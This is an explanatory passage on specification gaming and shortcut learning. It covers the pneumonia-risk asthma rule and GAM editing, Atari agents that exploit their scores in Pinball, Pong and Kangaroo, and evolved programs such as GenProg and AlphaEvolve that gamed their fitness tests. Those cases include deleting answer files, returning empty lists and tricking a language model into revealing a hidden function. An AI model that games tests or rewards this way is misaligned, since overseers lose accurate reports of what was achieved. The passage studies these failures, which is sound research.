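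The rule came from a project to predict which pneumonia patients could safely be treated at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 US hospitals, about 11% of whom died. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Each record had 46 variables, including age, asthma, blood pressure and laboratory results.

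One of the methods was a program that learned if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe it in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. One rule classed patients under 23 with enough oxygen in their blood as low risk. The doctors on the project wanted no more than about 1% of patients labelled "low risk" to die. One set of rules met this target, giving the label to 1,521 of the test patients, of whom 15 died. The test could not reveal a problem with asthma, because the asthmatic patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set.

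Neither of these 1990s papers mentions the asthma rule. The story comes from Caruana, a co-author of the 1997 study, and the explanation for the rule is less certain than most retellings suggest. The 2015 paper presents the intensive care as fact but gives no figures for it, while a 2022 paper that Caruana also co-wrote says only that researchers suspect earlier care was the reason.

### Why the researchers rejected the neural network

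According to Caruana and colleagues, neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each variable a single weight. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher. The 1997 study used a different measure, the share of predicted survivors who died, and found all eight models within one percentage point of each other. It estimated that reliably detecting a difference from logistic regression would require between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients, depending on the comparison. The researchers therefore gave up little accuracy on this dataset by rejecting the network.

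They could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by retraining the network without the asthma variable or without the asthmatic patients. But they worried that the network had probably learned other harmful patterns that nobody knew about. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for instance, the network might recommend sending them home. They used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but someone could correct this by changing the asthma weight to zero or making it positive.

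The worry was reasonable, because a more detailed readable model that Caruana and colleagues later fitted to the same data also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, says that the 1990s rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, and that the network had probably learned those patterns too. Nobody seems to have tested the network for this. A readable model can point to possible faults in a black box trained on the same data, but it doesn't explain the black box and may miss some of its faults.

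Some of the same researchers later drew a different lesson in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, where Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) found that a neural network did best among 11 models on a newer set of 2,287 patients. They argue that pneumonia is so common and costly that even small gains in prediction would improve care, so it is important to look for the most accurate model possible. The argument is good if the model predicts what doctors need to know.

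### One curve for each variable

Caruana and colleagues used a generalised additive model, or GAM, which adds up a separate contribution from each variable. Their version also includes selected pairs of variables:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The constant β₀ is the baseline. Each curve fⱼ gives the contribution of one variable, and each surface fᵢⱼ, usually shown as a heat map, gives the extra contribution of a pair of variables. The link function g converts the probability to a scale on which contributions can be added. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)).

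Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Caruana and colleagues built the curves from many small decision trees, which can follow bends and jumps. They fitted the single-variable curves first, then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs of variables by how much of the remaining error each explained, and kept the best 10. One of these pairs was age and cancer. Among patients with cancer, the extra risk was highest for the youngest.

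The accuracy on the 4,352 test patients was:

| Model | Readable | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.843 |
| GAM | yes | 0.854 |
| GAM with pairs | yes | 0.858 |
| Random forest (many decision trees averaged) | no | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (many simple models added in sequence) | no | 0.849 |

This comparison doesn't include the old neural network. If that network scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression, it performed about as well as the GAM with pairs.

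In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) also tested readable models and black boxes on these patients' data, averaging over five runs. The best GAMs got an AUC of 0.853, a random forest 0.845 and boosted trees 0.848. Readable models are sometimes less accurate, though. On a dataset of deaths in intensive care, the best GAM got 0.835 and the random forest 0.860.

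*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) argues that readable models are often preferable for high-stakes decisions based on tabular data, because explanations computed afterwards may not accurately describe how a model works. The argument is strongest when the readable model is about as accurate as the alternatives, as it was for pneumonia. It also assumes that people can interpret each variable, whereas a radiologist would learn very little from a curve for the brightness of one pixel in an X-ray.

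A GAM can also be too large to check carefully. Caruana and colleagues built a second one to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was as accurate as LogitBoost but had more than 4,000 terms. The researchers suggest showing a doctor only the terms that contribute most to one patient's score. This helps explain a single prediction, but a harmful term could go unnoticed if it rarely ranks near the top.

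### Reading and editing the curves

To read a curve, a clinician finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and reads off its contribution to the score. The age curve in the pneumonia model is flat at −0.27 up to about 50, crosses zero at about 70, and reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. It also has small jumps at 67 and 86, and a drop after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 could reflect retirement and changes in insurance, and that the drop probably occurs because there were very few patients that old.

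Some odd shapes in the model's curves came from how people recorded the data. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database stored both normal and missing heart rates as zero, so 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero.

The table shows how to calculate the score for a hypothetical 45-year-old with asthma. The baseline and the age term are from the paper, and the other numbers are invented.

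| Term | As learned | Asthma term removed | Asthma term made positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 45 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| All other terms | −1.30 | −1.30 | −1.30 |
| Asthma | −0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Total | −4.17 | −3.77 | −3.37 |
| Risk of death, 1 / (1 + e^−total) | 1.5% | 2.3% | 3.3% |

If the hospital admitted everyone with a predicted risk above 2% (also an invented figure), it would send this patient home under the learned model and admit them under either edited version. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so removing the asthma term treats the patient as average with respect to asthma, not as at higher risk because of it.

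In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) present GAM Changer, a tool they built for making such edits by hand. They loaded a GAM trained on the same pneumonia data and discussed it with a physician. They set the asthma effect to zero, smoothed the sudden rise in risk at age 86, and raised the curve for people over 100 to the level of slightly younger patients. The physician worried that a falsely low score could deprive the oldest patients of care.

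The tool recalculated the model's accuracy on 5,000 patients after each edit. Raising the curve for the oldest patients affected 28 people, and the model wrongly predicted death for two more of them than before, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether such an edit is right, because the records reflect outcomes under the care patients actually received. Wang and colleagues treat accuracy as secondary, which leaves the judgement of the person making the edit as the main safeguard against a bad one.

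Seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer on a loan model didn't always agree on what to change. The model gave slightly lower scores to people with almost no debt. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one of them to avoid penalising people for having no debt. Another participant worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they wanted to a model. GAM Changer keeps a history of edits and shows which groups each edit affects (the patients over 100 were disproportionately women), but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these features can't prevent someone from deliberately manipulating a model.

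### The right answer to a different question

The asthma pattern was not an accident of sampling, so more records from the same hospitals would not have removed it. The trouble is that the model learned the risk of death under existing care:

P(death | x) = Σₜ P(death | x, t) · P(t | x)

Here x is what the doctor knows about the patient, t is the kind of care, and P(t | x) is how often such patients received it. To decide whether to admit a patient, a doctor needs to compare the patient's risk at home with their risk in hospital. The average on the left-hand side doesn't contain that comparison.

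Suppose, with invented numbers, that pneumonia would kill 20% of asthmatic patients at home and 5% in intensive care, and 12% of other patients at home and 10% on an ordinary ward. If all the asthmatic patients go to intensive care and all the others go to the ward, the recorded death rates will be 5% and 10%. A model trained on these records correctly ranks the asthmatic patients as lower risk. But admission lowers their risk by 15 percentage points and the other patients' risk by only 2, so a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would choose the patients who benefit most from admission.

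Whether the asthma term is a mistake depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the unedited model is correct for insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under normal care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions.

This case fits the definition of specification gaming, with the recorded deaths as the flawed specification, so the fault is in the target as much as in the data. It also resembles a shortcut, because the correlation would no longer hold if doctors acted on the predictions and stopped giving asthmatic patients intensive care. In the traffic simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, an optimiser similarly destroyed the correlation that its reward depended on.

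The researchers already knew the target was imperfect. Ambrosino and colleagues wrote that any model trained on these records had really learned the risk of dying in hospital. The 1997 study explicitly stated the necessary assumption that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The asthma rule identified a group of patients for whom that assumption was probably false.

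Better data would help. The ideal experiment would assign patients at random to hospital or home, but the 1997 study rejected this as unethical because some severely ill people would go without hospital care. It suggested instead giving the prediction tool to randomly chosen doctors and comparing how their patients did with how other doctors' patients did.

The 2005 study added patients treated at home and broadened its definition of a bad outcome to include severe complications and some intensive care admissions as well as death. An asthmatic patient who arrived at intensive care with respiratory failure and survived would no longer count as a success. This probably weakens the link between asthma and low risk but may not remove it, because asthmatic patients who avoided getting that ill through early treatment would still look low-risk.

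### Effects that move between curves

A GAM's curves are faithful to the model, but another model that is just as accurate may have different curves. Chang and colleagues fitted GAMs in several ways to the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida to predict who would reoffend. The models had similar accuracy, but one showed almost no effect of race and another showed a strong one. Someone auditing only the first model could have concluded that the data had no racial bias.

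This can happen because related variables contain much of the same information. A fitting method designed to use few variables may assign the whole effect to the strongest one and leave the curves for the others flat. For finding bias, Chang and colleagues recommend methods that spread effects over more variables, but an editor then has more curves to correct.

The pneumonia data have several variables that overlap with asthma, including wheezing, chronic lung disease and a count of the patient's diseases that includes asthma. Suppose a model splits a protective effect of −0.40 into −0.25 for asthma and −0.15 for wheezing. Removing the asthma term still leaves a wheezing patient with −0.15. Deleting the asthma variable and retraining could be worse, because the new model might attribute more of the effect to wheezing.

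Adding a variable can also change the curves. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) says that if the pneumonia model were retrained with an added feature that is highly correlated with asthma, asthma by itself would probably raise the predicted risk. A record of how intensively each patient was treated might have this effect, but a doctor deciding on admission wouldn't have that information yet.

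The method used to fit the curves also affects which anomalies appear. In the intensive care data, Chang and colleagues found that tree-based risk curves for blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225. Doctors step up treatment at these thresholds, so the dips are probably smaller versions of the asthma problem. Splines, which are smooth curves, missed the dips. They also missed a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332 on a measure of lung function. This was the average value, which someone had filled in for patients without a measurement, and those patients were mostly healthier. However, when the researchers generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based models still drew a jump at 225. A jump in a curve is therefore a reason to investigate, but it may be an artefact of the fitting method.

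Recent work has improved these models, but they still need that investigation. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) argues that the surfaces for pairs of variables are often too irregular to compare meaningfully with expert knowledge. It restricts each surface to a simple hill-like shape, and on six datasets the resulting models were about as accurate as ordinary GAMs and came close to GAMs with unrestricted pairs. *FlagGAM* (2026) replaces smooth curves with readable rules. It warns that these rules may reflect bias or measurement artefacts, and cautions against treating them as diagnostic thresholds without expert validation.

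In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a new spline-based GAM with pairs on 300 datasets, where it ranked in the top third of about 30 methods. In 40 further tests, they left a region of the data out of training, and the model lost less accuracy on data from that region than LightGBM, a leading black-box method. The true relationship between the variables and the outcome stayed the same in those tests, so they did not test what happens when a correlation in the training data breaks down, as the one between asthma and survival would if hospitals began sending asthmatic patients home.

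## Atari agents with high scores and the wrong strategy

The pneumonia model only predicted outcomes, whereas a game-playing agent chooses actions. Researchers train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and adjusts its policy towards those that earn more reward. Games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, are a popular test because the score can serve as the reward. In Pinball, Pong and Kangaroo, agents reached high scores with strategies that nobody had intended.

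### Pinball without the flippers

Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a deep network that played Pinball better than people. They made heatmaps with the same method as for the horse photographs. After long training, relevance was concentrated on a few pixels around high-scoring switches. The flippers, which players normally use to keep the ball in play, had almost none.

The researchers then watched the games behind these heatmaps. The agent moved the ball to a switch without using the flippers and ran it over the switch four times, which activated a score multiplier. It then kept nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch, scoring indefinitely. A real pinball machine registers a "tilt" after a few strong shoves, and the player loses the ball. The Atari program also has a tilt rule, but the agent had learned to stay below its threshold.

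This is specification gaming because the flaw is in the program's rules. Lapuschkin and colleagues note that the agent might do well until someone updates the game to prevent excessive nudging.

The heatmaps were less essential here than for the horse classifier, because anyone who watched a whole game would have seen the ball rolling over a switch while the flippers stayed still. An intervention test was unnecessary for the same reason.

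The researchers used the same method on Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Over six training runs, the relevance shifted from the ball and the paddle to the corners of the playing field. By then the agent had learned to dig tunnels through the wall at the corners, which is a very efficient way to score. Lapuschkin and colleagues call the tunnels strategic and the nudging in pinball a loophole, but the heatmaps alone can't distinguish the two. To tell them apart, the researchers relied on knowing that good human players also dig tunnels and that a real pinball machine would penalize the nudging.

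### An agent with a readable policy

In Pong and Kangaroo, the researchers used agents that people could read. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that can base their decisions only on quantities with names, such as the distance between two objects. A stage that reduces the input to such quantities is called a concept bottleneck. The agent works in three steps, and a fourth makes its policy readable:

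1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen, with each one's type, size, colour, orientation, and current and previous position.
2. A set of functions that people chose in advance computes relations from this list, such as the vertical distance between two objects, an object's speed, or where its path will cross another object.
3. A small neural network, with two layers of 64 units, learns by reinforcement learning which action to choose from these relations.
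4. An algorithm called VIPER distils the network into a decision tree, and the tree then plays the game in its place.

In symbols, an ordinary deep agent goes straight from the screen s to an action a, while this one goes through the objects Ω and the relations Γ:

s → Ω → Γ → a

VIPER starts with a network because a network is much easier to train by trial and error than a tree. It then distils the network into a tree by imitation, recording what the network does in many situations and fitting a tree to those decisions. Next it lets the tree play, looks up what the network would have done in the situations the tree reached, and fits a new tree to the enlarged collection. It gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. The tree may not copy the network perfectly, but the tree is the final agent, so reading it is a faithful way to explain how that agent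 plays.

To explain one action, a person follows the path through the tree for that moment of the game. At one moment in Skiing, the agent steered right because the horizontal distance to the left flag was more than 15 pixels, which is a sensible reason. With some human guidance, the readable agents scored about as well as pixel-based agents or better on eight of nine games, and worse on Boxing.

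### A branch that compared the two paddles

In Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and scores when the ball gets past the other side. The agent should therefore move its paddle to where the ball is going. Delfosse and colleagues followed a path through the Pong tree and found that the decision depended on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and that the tree made little use of information about the ball.

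Lining up with the opponent is a strange way to play, so the researchers looked at how the opponent moves. The game's program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. They let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the positions in every tenth frame. The correlation between the two heights was 0.996, so the paddle's height accounts for more than 99% of the variance in the ball's. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue.

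Suppose the ball is 100 pixels from the top of the screen, the opponent's paddle is at 98 and the agent's is at 120. A rule that follows the ball and a rule that follows the opponent both move the agent's paddle up by about 20 pixels. If the opponent had stopped at 60, the second rule would move the agent's paddle to 60, and the agent would miss because the ball would pass 40 pixels from the centre of a paddle that is 16 pixels tall.

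Unlike in Pinball, watching the agent would not have revealed the strategy, because in normal play its paddle goes where a good player's would. The fault also differs from Pinball's, because the reward for winning points was correct and the agent relied on a spurious correlation between the opponent and the ball. This shortcut works indefinitely against the built-in opponent, so it matters only to someone who wants an agent that can play Pong in general.

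To test the finding, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The readable agents and the ordinary pixel-based ones both fell to about the level of random play. The result for the pixel-based agents matters most, because the researchers could only infer from the tree that those agents might share the fault.

### Heatmaps that fitted two strategies

Delfosse and colleagues also made heatmaps for pixel-based Pong agents trained with two algorithms. The heatmaps highlighted the three moving objects, which are the agent's paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle. A good player would attend to the same things. A viewer could reasonably conclude that the agent used the ball's position to place its paddle and the opponent's position to aim shots out of reach.

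The researchers say that the test with the hidden opponent casts doubt on both the faithfulness of such heatmaps and their level of detail. The evidence is stronger for the doubt about detail. The heatmaps correctly marked the opponent's paddle, which the agents did depend on. They would be unfaithful if the agents didn't use the ball, but hiding the opponent can't establish that.

The agent's strategy is in how it combines the positions, which a heatmap doesn't show. An agent that uses the opponent's paddle to aim and one that uses it to locate the ball could have the same heatmap. The tree branch was more informative because it showed two objects and the comparison between them.

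Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) had already warned about this kind of reading in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They reviewed how researchers used heatmaps of game-playing agents and found that the resulting explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. After testing such explanations with altered Atari games, they recommended using heatmaps to explore ideas about an agent but not to explain it. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) report in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that Atrey and colleagues found researchers had checked only 7% of such claims by experiment.

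Beylier and colleagues use heatmaps more carefully. They add up the relevance of each object's pixels, compare the totals between groups of agents, and then test the agents' behaviour. In Breakout, agents trained with the algorithms DQN and QR-DQN ended up with about 60% of their relevance on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score at times during training, while the A2C and PPO agents were hardly affected. Changing the wall or the score display made no measurable difference to either group.

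In this case the heatmaps led to a correct prediction about which agents would fail, because the question was how much the agents depended on the bricks. Heatmap totals for each object would not have exposed the Pong shortcut, since that required knowing what the agents used the opponent's paddle for.

### Pong agents that kept their scores

If the opponent is hidden, a pixel-based agent might fail simply because it has never seen a screen with only one paddle, so it is better to leave the opponent visible and change how it moves. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by editing the game's memory as it ran. Whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent, they overwrote the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the opponent stood still. This should make the game easier, and human players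 did improve.

In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) again hid the opponent, but tested agents with several kinds of input. Some agents saw pixels. Others received a list of objects with their positions, given either on the screen or relative to the agent's paddle. For each kind of list, the researchers trained a simple network and a transformer, which can relate the objects to one another.

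The table shows the scores from both studies. Pong scores range from −21 to 21, and random play gets about −20.7. The agents in the first six rows all took pixels as input and are named after their training algorithms.

| Study | Agent | Change to opponent | Normal score | Score after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blüml and colleagues | DQN | stands still | 19 | −15 |
| Blüml and colleagues | C51 | stands still | 5 | −13 |
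| Blüml and colleagues | PPO | stands still | 18 | −15 |
| Blüml and colleagues | IMPALA | stands still | 9 | 6 |
| Blüml and colleagues | i-DQN | stands still | 19 | −18 |
| Blüml and colleagues | M-DQN | stands still | 20 | −16 |
| Derstroff and colleagues | pixels (PPO) | hidden | 17 | 17 |
| Derstroff and colleagues | screen positions, simple network | hidden | 18 | −19 |
| Derstroff and colleagues | screen positions, transformer | hidden | 18 | −20 |
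| Derstroff and colleagues | relative positions, simple network | hidden | 18 | 18 |
| Derstroff and colleagues | relative positions, transformer | hidden | 13 | 14 |

The scores of five of the six agents in the 2025 study collapsed even though the opponent was still visible, which is good evidence that they had relied on its movements. But the IMPALA agent kept most of its score, and the pixel-based agents in the 2026 study lost nothing when the opponent disappeared. The 2024 result doesn't hold for every deep agent. The shortcut was available to all of them, but some did not come to depend on it, and it isn't clear why. The three studies come from overlapping teams at the Technical University of Darmstadt, but they differ in training length, software and other details.

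Giving an agent relative positions may help, because it then doesn't have to work out the distance to the ball. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the readable agent from 2024 also had the distance between its paddle and the ball among its relations, and it still learned to use the opponent.

The pixel-based agents that did well without the opponent had a different weakness. Their average score fell from 17 to −19 when Derstroff and colleagues shifted the whole picture slightly, without cutting anything off. Passing one intervention test rules out dependence on one cue, but an agent may still depend on others.

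### Points for punching monkeys

In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who must climb from the bottom floor to the top, where monkeys are holding her joey captive. The player gets points for reaching the joey, but also for collecting fruit and punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues say that an agent can earn more points in total by punching monkeys than by climbing to the joey, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight.

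This is specification gaming because the score is a poor proxy for the rescue. That judgement assumes, as the researchers did, that the rescue in the game's story is the intended goal. If the goal were only a high score, the strategy would not be wrong.

The 2024 scores fit this account less well than one would expect. The readable agent that stayed at the bottom averaged 2,777 points, while a version that the researchers guided to the joey averaged 4,050, so fighting was not the highest-scoring strategy found in that experiment. The unguided agent may have settled for the first reliable source of points it discovered.

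Agents with more training do support the claim. Those in the study by Blüml and colleagues trained on 200 million frames, ten times as many, and the PPO agent averaged 13,525 points. The researchers then removed the monkeys and their coconuts, leaving the kangaroo a clear path to her joey. The PPO agent scored 0, and none of the other five averaged more than 81, so their high scores had depended on the monkeys and coconuts being there.

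### Removing an input or adding a reward

Once Delfosse and colleagues knew about the Pong shortcut, they deleted the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the readable agent. The new agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible. It averaged 17.5 points in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and won by returning steep shots that the opponent struggled to catch.

Deleting an input also removes its legitimate uses. An agent that can't see the opponent can't aim the ball away from it, although in Pong this didn't noticeably hurt performance. A pixel-based agent has no list of inputs from which to delete the opponent, so someone would have to edit it out of every frame.

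The other remedy is to add a reward. Since the relations have names, a person can write extra rewards in terms of them:

R = Σ α_g · g

Here g is the value of a relation, such as the distance from the paddle to the ball, and α_g is a positive or negative number that a person chooses for it. When the researchers rewarded the Pong agent for keeping its paddle level with the ball, it no longer relied on the opponent. It also had more successes to learn from, because at the start of training it made a winning shot about every 820 steps, compared with about every 2,200 without the extra reward.

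In Kangaroo, the readable agent received an extra reward for progress along the route to the joey. The kangaroo has to go right on one floor and left on the next. The agent gained a point for each pixel it moved in the correct direction and a fifth of a point for each pixel it climbed. It lost a point for each pixel it moved in the wrong direction, so pacing to and fro on one floor gained nothing. With this reward, the agent completed the level in every evaluation, which neither the unguided version nor the pixel-based agent did.

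An added reward is part of the specification, so an agent can game it too. This happened in Skiing, where the player has to pass between pairs of flags. The game rewards this only at the end of the run, which makes it hard for an agent to learn what it did right. The researchers first added a reward for being close to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them and stay there. A further reward for speed solved the problem. The final agent averaged −6,530, compared with −4,336 for a human player and −17,098 for random play.

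### What the readable agent depends on

The readable tree depends on the first two steps working. In these experiments, the object extractor was nearly perfect because it read the objects' positions from the game's memory instead of recognising them on the screen. A robot that relies on a camera can't get object positions this way.

Delfosse and colleagues simulated a worse extractor by making it miss objects 5% of the time and adding random errors to the positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in each direction. The agents learned about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo. But these agents used the neural network to choose their actions, not the readable decision tree, so the test doesn't show how well the tree would perform with the same errors.

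The tree depends more on the choice of relations than the network does. Removing the relations and leaving only the objects' own properties made the network significantly worse on one of the nine games and the tree on six. A network can compute a distance from two positions, but each branch of a tree normally compares a single number with a threshold, so a tree needs many branches to approximate a distance it isn't given. Distances and speeds also can't capture some important information, such as the layout of the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

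The relations also limit which faults a person can find. The Pong shortcut appeared as one obvious branch of the tree because someone had included the vertical distance between any two objects as a relation. If the agent had relied on something that none of the relations measured, the tree could have shown it only indirectly, if at all.

Relative positions require a similar choice of which object to measure from. Derstroff and colleagues tested this in a simple game of tag. A transformer agent made about 22 catches per game when positions were relative to itself, but fewer than one when they were relative to an irrelevant moving object. The researchers also assumed a perfect object extractor.

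### Simpler versions of the same games

Blüml and colleagues edited games to find out how common shortcuts are among agents. They chose changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same, such as different colours, stopped cars or fewer enemies. Earlier tests had often made games harder, so a lower score might only have reflected the added difficulty.

To check this, they recruited about 130 people, each to play one of 15 games. Each person practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the changed version, in that order, for 15 minutes each. People improved on 13 of the games. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze.

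The researchers measured how much of its advantage over random play each agent gained or lost:

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

M and R are the scores of the agent and of random play in the original game, and M′ and R′ are the same scores in the changed version. The PPO agent's Pong score fell from 18 to −15. If random play scores −20.7 in both versions, the change is (5.7 − 38.7) / 38.7, or about −85%.

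Most of the pixel-based agents did badly. Even IMPALA, the most robust of them, lost more than half of its advantage on 10 of the 15 games. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the researchers stopped all the cars. The IMPALA agent still crossed about as often as before, but the PPO agent's score fell from 31 to about 8, and the other four agents' scores fell from between 27 and 34 to almost zero.

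Changes of colour hardly affected agents that received objects instead of pixels. The concept-bottleneck agents with decision trees were the most robust overall, losing about 20% across a larger set of variations and less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. But all the object-based agents had large losses on most of the changes to how a game works. Blüml and colleagues conclude that objects help but are not enough. This agrees with the Pong result, where the agent had a clean list of objects and still followed the wrong one.

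They attribute the losses to shortcuts, which is probably too simple. A change can make a game easier and still put the agent in situations it has never encountered. An agent that has only ever crossed moving traffic may have no useful response to a stationary car, even if it never relied on a spurious cue. Kangaroo's losses have a different cause, since the agents were doing what the score had rewarded until the monkeys disappeared. A large drop shows that a policy is narrow, but identifying the cue it relies on requires a more specific change, like the opponent that stands still.

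Such changes have been awkward to make. The games' source code isn't public, so researchers had to find the right memory cells and overwrite them. *JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds Atari games from scratch with the rules and objects exposed, so researchers can edit them directly.

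## Evolved designs, plans and programs that exploited their objective

Evolutionary algorithms were exploiting flawed objectives long before deep networks played Atari games. These algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, score each one with a formula called a fitness function, and fill the next generation with altered copies of the best. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 accounts of surprising results from more than 50 researchers in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They think the most common surprise is probably a fitness function that doesn't measure what its author wanted.

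### How people noticed the early cases

Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures, made of connected blocks, to jump as high as possible. His first fitness function was the greatest height reached by a creature's centre of gravity. Most of the creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were just tall towers that never moved. Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some very tall creatures scored almost ten times better than before. When he watched them, he saw that they were made of a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump.

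In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Their scores were too good for such a hard problem, which was his first clue that something was wrong. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the physics simulator. The evolved software applied such enormous force that the number became too large for the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and gave a perfect score.

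GenProg, which repairs programs by evolution, exploited flawed tests. Its fitness function was the number of tests a repaired program passed. The tests for a faulty sorting program checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

In another GenProg experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. Many programs suddenly received perfect scores, but when the researchers read the code, they found that the programs were still clearly broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and without those files the tests gave every program full marks. Most of the high-scoring programs had done nothing unusual, and even a complete explanation of one of them would not have mentioned the deletion, so the researchers also had to examine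 the tests.

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune found a shortcut by looking at the structure of small neural networks. The networks controlled agents that had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what the agent sensed. A closer analysis showed that the experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could get every answer right by reversing its last result. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

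A suspicious solution can also be sound. Babak Hodjat evolved a set of rules for routing signals, and it seemed too small to do the job. He and his colleagues tested it on every possible input, expecting to expose a bug in the scoring, but it was right every time. They read the code and found that it relied on the order in which the software evaluated the rules, so it needed fewer of them.

These accounts can't show how often inspection works, because Lehman and colleagues could collect only exploits that someone had noticed. The published successes of heatmaps can't show this either.

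### Mathematical programs that exploited their scorers

Recent systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve use a language model to change each program instead of changing it at random. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several, but it also found loopholes in some of the scoring programs.

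One of the problems asks how large this ratio can be for any function f:

min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx / (∫ |f(x)| dx)²

Mathematicians had already proved that the true score can't exceed 0.411. The scoring program estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. In every run, it eventually proposed a very irregular function that got an impossibly high score.

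In a simpler example of how this can happen, a program estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 by averaging the curve's height at ten points. If the curve is zero except for a very narrow spike of height 5 at each of those points, the area under it is almost zero, but the program's estimate is 5. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, which cannot contain spikes narrower than a step.

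The proved limit made this exploit easy to recognise. On other problems, the researchers checked the results without needing to understand the program that produced them. They recalculated the areas of some geometric constructions by a second method, and in one case had another AI system write a proof that the proof checker Lean could verify.

A scorer can also check too few cases. The hardest problem at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover an n × n grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a program that worked for all n but scored it only when n was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for every perfect square, using n + 2√n − 3 tiles. When the researchers ran one of them on other values of n, the results were inconsistent.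 Some of the programs had reached the optimal number of tiles without using the underlying mathematical principle.

In two further experiments, the evolved programs could question cheap language models. In the first, they had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a model that knew it but had been told not to reveal it. AlphaEvolve found questions that made the model mention the function in its reply, and the best programs were soon just those that tricked it fastest. The researchers then accepted only "yes" or "no" as a reply.

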